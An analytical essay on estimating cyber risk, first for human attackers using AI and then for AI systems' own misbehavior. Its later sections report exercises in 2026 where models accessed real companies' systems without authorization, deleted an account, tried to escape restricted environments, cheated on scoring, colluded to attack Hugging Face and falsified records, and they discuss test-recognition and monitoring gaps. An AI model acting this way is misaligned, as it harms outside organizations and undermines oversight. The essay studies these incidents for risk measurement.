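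This requires a description of the attack, an estimate or test of its chance of success, and the cost of a loss. *An Experimental Approach for Estimating Cyber Risk* (Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring the risk of compromise by experiment, using capture-the-flag contests and cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of computer networks built for practice. If 40 teams attacked a copy of a company's network and 12 got in, the estimated chance of success would be 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 18% to 45%. This is better evidence than a guess about where attackers and defenses fall on a percentile scale. But those teams may be more or less skilled than the criminals the company will face, and the experiment doesn't test the estimate against real attacks.

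Such tests are good at finding the weakest defense. If the same team breaks into site B in half of its attempts and site A in a tenth, and a break-in would do equal damage at both, B needs attention first. The company can know this without knowing how often anyone will attack, as long as attackers are about equally interested in both sites or can easily switch between them.

The tests cannot show how much to spend. Suppose a measure costs $200,000 a year and reduces an attack's chance of success at one site from 50% to 10%, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The measure saves $400,000 per attack on average, so it pays for itself if the site would face at least one attack every two years, but the tests don't measure how often attacks happen. Comparing different kinds of attack raises the same problem. If criminals attempt a fraud every day, preventing it may deserve more money than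 preventing a burglary, even if the fraud succeeds 5% of the time and the burglary 80%.

In *Assessing the risk reducing effect of measures against intelligent attacks*, Askeland, Flage and Guikema (2021) compared four ways of judging defenses, using the theft of paintings from a museum as an example. One ignored the probability of attack, and two of the others were game theory and conventional probabilistic risk analysis. They found that each approach's assumptions influenced its conclusions about the defenses. Leaving out the probability of attack avoids a doubtful number, but a manager who then spends the same amount on every serious scenario is treating them as about equally likely.

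### Have guesses about frequency become guesses about motives?

A skeptic could say that adversarial risk analysis only replaces one guess with another. Instead of guessing that 90% of attackers would choose site A, the defender guesses that A is worth between 0.6 and 4.6 times as much as B to an attacker, a ratio that nobody has measured either.

Past attacks don't settle it. A range of 0.2 to 8.2 also gives a 90% probability of choosing A when the success rates are equal, so it fits the company's history just as well. The two ranges disagree about what will happen after the company hardens A. If each loss costs $1 million, the yearly savings are as follows:

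| Assumption | Success at A cut to 25% | Success at A cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep the old split | $225,000 | $360,000 |
| Value ratio of 0.6 to 4.6 | $162,500 | $0 |
| Value ratio of 0.2 to 8.2 | $193,750 | $160,000 |

The skeptic is right that the answer depends on a guess about motives, but such a guess at least lets the analyst calculate how attackers would react, whereas a fixed split assumes they won't. The company also may not need an accurate guess. At $150,000 a year, the smaller improvement is worth buying under all three assumptions. At $200,000, the larger one is worth buying only if attackers don't react, which is the least believable of the three. If the larger one costs only $100,000, however, the two ranges lead to opposite decisions, and the company needs better evidence about what attackers want.

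*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) provides some evidence for such a model. Allodi infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study the economic factors behind attackers' decisions, which had been largely unquantified. Market prices can help an analyst estimate what an attack costs and what stolen data is worth. They are less useful for modeling a spy or an angry employee, who may not want money.

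*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people forecast better when they think about motives. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain estimated the probability that, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated each probability directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person in question would act, and the actual chance of success.

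Gomez and colleagues combined the last two answers in four ways. The strictest rule put the probability that the person would act at 100% if the chance of success was above the minimum and at 0% if it was below. This rule did worse than the direct forecasts. The three less strict rules did better, including one based on adversarial risk analysis, which allowed for the forecaster's uncertainty about both estimates.

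This support is weaker than it seems. About half of the combined forecasts had a Brier score above 0.25, which means they were on the wrong side of 50% about as often as a coin toss would be. The softer rules may have scored better mainly because they made overconfident people's forecasts less extreme. One of them could never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. The test also covered only three events, none of them a cyberattack. Averaging the forecasts of participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions gave a better score of 0.194, though this is also based on only three outcomes.

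Better evidence supports a simple model of criminals who attack large numbers of computers. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the fact that writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw, takes effort. An attacker should therefore keep using an old exploit until the flaw has been fixed on so many computers that a new exploit is worth the effort. The model predicts that mass attackers will usually have one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to switch to new exploits.

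They tested this using data collected in July 2013 on attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. The predictions largely held. Even among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. In the main exception, which involved two flaws in Internet Explorer, the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and so took very little work to write.

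This suggests that mass attackers adapt more slowly than critics of fixed rates fear, and offers a reason why. But the model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the test checked the direction of each effect, not whether the model could forecast attacks. The slow pace also depends on the effort needed to write exploits. If writing them took almost no effort, attackers could switch at any time.

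The model also doesn't cover attackers who pick out a particular company. In an earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) wrote that nobody can predict such an attacker's motive and target in advance, and that there is little or no data to check a model against. For these attacks, Allodi and Massacci put more weight on planning how to respond.

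## What happens when the method is applied to attackers who use AI?

Criminals can use AI to write phishing emails, search for software flaws or automate parts of an attack. Past attack rates are a poor guide to how much harm AI will add, because most of the records come from attackers who had weaker AI or none.

In December 2025, a team led by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first detailed attempts to estimate the added harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each, they calculated the expected yearly damage worldwide as

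number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The product of the first two factors is FAIR's threat event frequency, and the third is susceptibility. There is no separate probability of action, so experts have to account for the attacker's decision whether to act when they estimate the first two factors.

### The six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, describe the method in six steps:

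1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the attack into stages that must all succeed.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get little or no help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose an indicator of what AI systems can do, such as the hardest task they can complete on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
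5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system at a given level of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

In the last step, each run of the simulation uses one expert's estimates for all the factors. If that expert's estimates are all high, the run multiplies them together, which is correct when errors are related.

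### A ransomware gang without AI

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

The most likely baseline values are 10 such gangs worldwide, 200 attempts a year by each, and a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the 70% of victims who pay nothing, and $650,000 in recovery. This gives

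10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the success rates at nine stages. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its software, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on.

To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 "affiliates", who use ransomware supplied by its developers in return for a share of the proceeds. They assumed that about a third are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

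The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates. The first, based on the gang's working hours, was 150. The second was 400, which assumes that the gang needs one ransom a month to stay motivated. The third was 350, based on past attacks, with three or four successes a year per person, ten people per gang and a success rate of about 10%.

The last calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Some of the records behind it count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. If a gang of ten has three or four successes between them, the same arithmetic gives about 35 attempts a year. If the successes are per person but the success rate is the study's own 6.4%, the result is about 550. Both results fall outside the study's range of 75 to 500.

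The estimate of successful attacks is better supported. The baseline implies 128 a year. One of the study's sources reports that ransomware groups of all kinds claimed roughly 600 to 800 attacks a month in early 2025. Applying the same shares to that total gives about 110 to 150 a year, if ten-person gangs attack about as often as other affiliates. So the product of attempts and success rate may be roughly right even if both are badly wrong. This supports the Open Group's advice to estimate as high in the tree as the evidence allows. But AI may affect attempts and success differently, so an analyst who wants to predict its effect needs to estimate each separately.

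### What experts expected AI to change

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine accepted. They took part in a Delphi study, giving estimates, discussing them and then estimating again. They estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 best guesses per round, each with a range and a level of confidence.

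The table gives the baseline values and some of the arguments from the discussion.

| Factor | Baseline | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | Newcomers could attack without joining an established ransomware operation | The main barrier is being accepted as an affiliate; one operation, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | AI saves time on finding flaws and writing exploits | More attacks might attract too much attention |
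| Chance of success | 6.4% | AI could make break-ins far more reliable | Success depends heavily on the victim's defenses |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | AI could find more valuable data to steal | Gangs already demand what they think the victim can afford |

If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 90%, for example, the yearly damage would triple to about $313 million. Both changes are invented, but they show how moderate effects on separate factors multiply.

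The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that this may simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1. That is probably part of the explanation, but the limit also matters in practice. The experts reconsidered five of the nine stages of the attack. Even if AI made all five certain to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise about ninefold, to 59%. The number of gangs or attempts has no such limit, so a bad estimate of frequency can distort the total more than a bad estimate of the chance of success.

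The arguments in the table suggest another reason. Experts can partly judge whether an AI system could exploit a flaw from the tasks it completes. But whether a gang would want to attack twice as often depends on how much it fears the police and wants money, which benchmarks do not measure. Murray and colleagues say this is hard to take into account.

Other parts of the estimate are weak besides frequency. There was wide disagreement about the damage per attack, for example. Murray and colleagues analyzed the uncertainty in all nine scenarios and found that the four factors contributed similar amounts, but eight of those scenarios relied on language models to estimate AI's effect.

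### Language models in place of experts

Human experts were too scarce and expensive to cover every scenario. For the eight they did not cover, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and an expert in network defense. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

Both human experts and the model made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the experts predicted a total increase in risk more than ten times the model's.

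A gap that large can come from moderate differences in several factors. If the model's estimates of gangs, attempts and damage are each 54% lower than the human experts', their product is about a tenth as large. The human experts may be the ones who are wrong, since nobody knows the true values. But the two methods agree only on the factor that is easiest to test.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell.

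The model's output attributed the decreases to the possibility that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline, which can lower the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, a PERT curve with a most likely value of 10 gangs and a range of 1 to 40 has a mean of 13.5. If the range narrows to 7 to 13 and the most likely value stays at 10, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated risk drops by 26%.

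Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. This is reasonable if the errors are similar across scenarios. However, the problem with the ranges is worse for scenarios with a more lopsided baseline, so it could change the order of the scenarios as well as the size of the estimates.

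### Benchmarks that go out of date

The indicators were two benchmarks. Cybench, from 2024, consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, from 2025, uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Scores on Cybench rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran.

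Murray and colleagues had to improvise to turn a benchmark score into an input for their model. The best system they knew of on BountyBench had found five flaws, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added up these ranks and treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, because the ranks from 1 to 14 have almost the same sum. The real system had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

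The study's "state of the art" is more than a year old, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The study also estimated the risk from an AI system that can reliably complete every task on both benchmarks, and that risk was considerably higher. Those estimates may now better reflect the systems attackers can use. But once AI systems can complete every task, analysts can no longer use the benchmarks to tell which systems are more dangerous, so they need harder tests and new estimates.

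### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The method adjusts the attack rate for changes in the attackers' AI, which is an improvement on using last year's figure, but it doesn't adjust for changes in defenses. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will. They also assumed that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. Both choices raise the estimates.

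Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI would lead attackers to choose bigger targets. For ransomware, the estimates did not clearly show this. For attacks on electricity networks, the number of attackers grew more for large networks than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

An entirely new kind of attack is harder to handle. If no amateur hacker attacks uranium-processing plants today, the baseline frequency is zero. Multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero, so an expert would have to invent a frequency.

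### Thresholds and Bayesian networks

Some researchers want such estimates mainly to decide when an AI system is too dangerous to release. AI companies have published thresholds for this, but many are vague. Microsoft's, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with little skill. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticize such wording and yes-or-no cutoffs. They propose using Bayesian networks to calculate the probability that a risk has become intolerable.

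In such a network, an arrow might run from how independently an AI system can work to how easily attackers can scale up. Experts supply the first probabilities, and the analyst treats each judgment as equivalent to a certain number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of AI-written phishing emails would fool the recipient, and the analyst gives this the weight of ten cases. If 12 of 20 real test emails then succeed, the new estimate is (3 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 50%. The network then updates every probability that depends on this estimate.

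Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. The contrast is overstated, because Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, run Monte Carlo simulations on them and fill many of the gaps in the data with expert judgment. The main difference is that SaferAI's networks are for calculating the damage from one kind of attack, while those Jackson and colleagues propose would also help to trace a risk back to its causes and compare defenses.

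A network of this kind makes it easier to add evidence where evidence exists. Test emails, for example, can improve an estimate of how often phishing succeeds, but not of how many more criminals will take it up. Statistics also cannot settle how much risk is intolerable, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers behind both proposals discussed these problems at a workshop with 22 experts. The resulting paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., September 2026), objects that frameworks such as FAIR assume fairly stable human attackers and cannot represent rapid changes in what AI can do. Human attackers also change, as the rise of ransomware showed. AI may differ mostly in how fast it changes, but that speed matters to anyone who relies on a yearly estimate.

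A standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other, because its arrows cannot form a loop. To model these responses, an analyst has to add new variables for each period and find probabilities for all of them. The workshop paper suggests updating models when something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates.

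Workshop participants thought many current estimates are effectively lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible attacks. They are right about coverage, but an estimate for a single scenario can still be too high, especially if it leaves out defenders' responses.

They also worried about using language models to estimate the risks of language models, since a more capable system might bias the answers. The estimates are hard to test against real events because the worst events have not happened. The paper proposes checking parts of a model against controlled trials, such as those that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. Such trials would be valuable, but they mostly test the probability of success, which was already the least disputed factor.

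### Do published numbers help?

Murray and colleagues' best argument for publishing such uncertain figures is that experts can see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both say AI will "significantly" increase ransomware may not notice that one expects more gangs and the other more successful break-ins. Their own study supports this argument, because its published calculations show that the figure of 200 attempts depends on whether an affiliate is a person or a gang.

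However, finding a disagreement doesn't resolve it. The experts' numbers showed that they disagreed about frequency, but the reasons came from their written explanations and the discussion. A careful discussion without numbers might have uncovered some of the same reasons, though probably not how much each one mattered.

The companion paper also argues that numbers, unlike vague warnings, can be proved wrong. A predicted tenfold increase in damage should be testable in this way. A doubling would be much harder to detect, because ransom payments already vary by about that much. The security company Sophos found that the average payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. Even if damage clearly rose, analysts would have trouble telling how much of the increase AI caused, since incident records often lack details of the tools attackers used.

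## Can the same method put a rate on an AI system's own misbehavior?

During test exercises in 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of real organizations that nobody had asked them to attack. An analyst can estimate a yearly rate for such acts with FAIR's formulas after changing what each factor counts.

| FAIR factor | Equivalent for an AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
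| Contact frequency | Opportunities to gain something by breaking a rule | 1,000 a year |
| Probability of action | Propensity, the chance that the system breaks the rule when it has the opportunity | 2% |
| Susceptibility | The chance that the safeguards fail to stop the act | 10% |
| Loss event frequency | Harmful acts that succeed | 2 a year |

An opportunity might be a task that the system can finish only by exceeding its permissions. These figures give an expected 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 loss events a year. If the acts are independent, the Poisson formula gives an 86% chance of at least one loss event that year.

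FAIR analysts usually skip the probability of action and estimate the number of attempts directly. That is harder for AI misbehavior because few serious attempts are on record and a new version of a system may behave differently from the last one.

### One model, many copies

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so a flaw in one copy is present in all of them.

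Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that its deployed version breaks the rule at every opportunity, and a 49 in 50 chance that it never does. The average propensity is still 2%, and the expected number of loss events is still 2. But the chance of any loss event during the year falls from 86% to about 2%, and the bad case would produce about 100 loss events. The 10,000 criminals in the earlier example produced a fairly steady total because they decided independently. A thousand copies of one model tend to behave alike, so they are more like a single criminal with a thousand opportunities.

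In the bad case, the number of loss events depends on how soon someone notices the misbehavior. The safeguards in the example stop nine acts out of ten. If the developer notices the first blocked act and withdraws the system immediately, it should expect only about 0.1 loss events before the withdrawal. If nobody checks the records for three months, it should expect about 25.

Deploying new versions spreads the risk. If the developer deploys five versions a year, each with 200 opportunities and its own 1 in 50 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad version is about 10%, and each bad version causes about 20 loss events. The average is again 2 loss events a year. But versions that come from similar training may share a flaw, so five versions probably amount to fewer than five independent chances of a bad one.

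In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes three ways a model might cause serious harm. It might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. Persistent pursuit is close to the 1 in 50 case. Innocent mistakes are more like valve failures, and a steady rate may describe them reasonably well. Goals that appear only in some situations are the hardest to put a rate on, because the analyst must know which situations trigger them and how often those situations occur.

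### Replaying the decision

AI developers can put the same system in roughly the same situation a hundred times, with a different safeguard each time. Criminologists cannot repeat a burglary this way to compare alarms.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In each, the model was supposed to find hidden information in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. For three of the incidents, Anthropic returned the models to particular points in the record, changed the information they saw, and counted how often they carried on.

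One of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. In the replays, it interacted with the real company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

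The Open Group has no formula for turning an attacker's perceptions into a probability of action, but Anthropic could measure the effect of each cue on this model in this situation. The result still depends on what counts as acting. In most of the 69% of replays where the model acted, it only read pages or data. In 21% of all replays, it did something more serious, such as changing something, scanning the system or trying to get past a login, and the notice cut that rate to 2%.

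Anthropic also varied the incentives. An unreleased research model had moved on to outside systems after its intended target stopped working. Anthropic replayed the episode from the moment the target failed, with new instructions that let the model abandon an impossible task without penalty. The model abandoned the task in every one of these replays.

Propensity can also change during a task. In replays, Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5, the model in another of the incidents, that only certain systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a rate from short tests may be too low for long tasks.

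The research model eventually stopped by itself, after writing in its reasoning that a real company was out of scope. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If the chances are closely linked, a run that does not stop early may never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely, so the chances may not be independent even within a single run.

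Testers can also simulate acts that have not yet caused harm, such as an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) altering records or hiding a change to computer code. In a post on such simulations, Anthropic argues that they give developers and evaluators something definite to measure. Testers can control both the temptation and the record of what happens next, while researchers who study criminals rarely have that much control over either.

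### When the system recognizes the test

Anthropic then simulated the incidents and ran its models through the simulations from the start. The table shows how often three models took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise and how often they tried to leave a restricted environment during other computing tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the environment |
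|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The figures in the first column come from 150 runs per model, so chance alone would move them by no more than about eight points either way. The improvement since Mythos 5 is therefore real, at least in this exercise. But a model's propensity to misbehave varies with the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, ranked fifth of eight for harmful actions, at 27%, but worst for attempts to leave the environment, at 70%.

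Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke misbehavior. Nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. This contact frequency can matter more than the propensity. Suppose a model with a 33% propensity handles 100 million tasks a year. We would expect about 33 harmful acts a year if one task in a million creates the same conditions, but only about one every 30 years if one in a billion does.

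The models may also have recognized that they were in a test. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The models might behave better if they believed the situation was real, in which case the test rates are too high.

Other evidence suggests that a test can make the propensity look too low instead. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the behavior of Claude Opus 4.6, which generally became more compliant. An analyst can't correct for test recognition with a single factor, because the direction of the error may vary between models and situations.

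### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and the system never misbehaves. If the system's probability of misbehaving in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 0.1%.

The system in the first example has 1,000 opportunities a year and safeguards that fail 10% of the time, so this bound means at most 0.1 loss events a year. If a system had 10 million opportunities a year and the same safeguard failure rate, the same clean record would allow for up to 1,000 loss events a year. The developer would need about 3 million clean trials to lower that limit to one a year.

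The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the system nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evidence is closer to 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. Anthropic had this problem in its replays, and notes that more samples from the same points would have added little precision because the results were highly correlated.

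Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real opportunities are of a kind missing from the tests, and the system breaks the rule in all of them. Its propensity in use is then at least 1%, ten times the bound, and more trials of the same kind would never reveal it. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, and the company's pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

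A finding of no misbehavior is more convincing if the same test catches a system known to misbehave. Anthropic built a simplified version of the OpenAI incident. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that the test can detect the propensity, though only in the simplified situation.

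Ordinary use also provides clean trials. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions (roughly, those that conflict with its developers' intentions or with ordinary ethics) was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

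Those weeks are good evidence against frequent and obvious harm, but weaker evidence against acts that nobody has looked for. In January 2026, an early version of the same model broke into an outside organization's system during an exercise, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The incident doesn't refute METR's conclusion, because it was far from catastrophic and did not occur in public use, but it shows that there may be no known incidents only because nobody has searched for them.

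### What should the incidents be divided by?

The four incidents in Anthropic's assessment involved seven runs, because the same company was attacked in four runs of one exercise. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs. A later search covered 481 million records of many kinds, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access or otherwise needed a closer look.

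| Runs with an incident | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | All 481 million records | 1 in 69 million |
| 7 | The 9.2 million that needed a closer look | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 6 | The 141,000 in the first search | 1 in 23,500 |

The highest rate is almost 3,000 times the lowest, whereas Cyentia's choice of which companies to count changed its rate by a factor of 25 at most. None of the three denominators is limited to runs in which breaking a rule was both possible and useful. Most of the 481 million records presumably offered no such opportunity, so "1 in 69 million" is a poor estimate of the propensity to break rules.

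The numerator is also open to dispute. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to treat real targets as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it called the behavior misaligned. An analyst counting deliberate misbehavior in the same runs might have recorded no events in July and six in September.

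The count also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Incidents enter the record only if somebody finds them. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident, found later, had gone undetected for about seven. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A rise in recorded incidents during 2026 may therefore partly reflect more searching, much as better sensors raised the number of software flaws with recorded attacks.

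The OpenAI case shows that a count of agents can be misleading. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found during six days at the company. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

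| Agents that joined the attack | Among which agents |
|---|---|
| About 2% | All those launched, if there were 30,000 |
| About 58% | The 1,200 that exchanged messages |
| Over 90% | The 533 active on the message board once the attack had gathered pace |

The incident is closer to one observation than to 700, because the agents' behavior was not independent. Most agents joined quickly once others had started, as in the self-exciting models that actuaries use for computer worms, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model. An analyst who treated the 2% as an independent chance for each agent would expect between about 650 and 750 attackers the next time OpenAI ran 30,000 agents. That range is too narrow, since there might be hardly any attackers or thousands, depending on whether the agents could find each other.

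The exercises created many of the opportunities for misbehavior. Between 30% and 40% of the target programs are thought to be impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. Removing the impossible tasks could greatly reduce the number of incidents without changing the model's propensity to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues do not estimate how often such incidents happen. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether this one was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Expert judgment may not provide that estimate either, since one of the three investigators later wrote a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

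Counting at this scale also depends on AI. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught it making errors. They saw no sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out. About 7% of the records they studied also contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests. Insurers that count burglary claims don't usually have to worry about the burglars tampering with the records.

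### Rates for common misbehavior

Developers already publish some rates for less serious acts. The *System Card* (2026) that accompanied Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview includes results from monitoring the model's use. According to the online summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its individual responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%.

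These rates can help a developer compare versions of a model, as long as the monitoring stays the same. They don't measure the model's propensity to misbehave, because in most responses it has no reason to circumvent anything. If it had a reason in one response in 1,000, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would mean that it broke the rule in 10% of those cases. Even a small rate can add up to many acts, since 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000.

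Some rates use a denominator that leaves out many cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a summary by URIBurner. If a fifth of all runs succeeded, successful cheating would occur in at least 3% of all runs. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat would have to be counted separately.

### "Very low", "low" and what they mean

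Anthropic states the likelihood of catastrophic misbehavior in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in a series of reports. The following ratings come from that report and its successors.

| Date | Models | Risk |
|---|---|---|
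| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). An early version of that update groups the evidence under the model's usage, capabilities and propensities. Anthropic says it had seen the model show some willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Usage corresponds roughly to opportunities, so the early version includes two of FAIR's factors but doesn't put numbers on them.

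The summary of the models' system card first listed the June rating as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating rose to "low" in August. The labels alone don't show whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The August report is more systematic than the labels suggest. As the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic divides the risk according to whether the misalignment is already known and whether it would appear in many situations or only a few. It then treats each part as a product:

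risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

This is close to FAIR's structure, but Anthropic rates the terms with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Phrases have no rule for multiplication, which is why NIST's table gives an attack a higher overall likelihood than its first step.

The blogger thinks the formula is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure its terms. Another objection is that the terms are linked. If a model is misaligned across many situations and Anthropic does not know it, Anthropic's monitoring has already failed and is less likely to prevent the harm. The analyst therefore has to estimate the last term assuming that the safeguards are worse than they seem. thezvi also doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehavior, since it found the incidents among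 those 141,000 exercises only when it went back to look.

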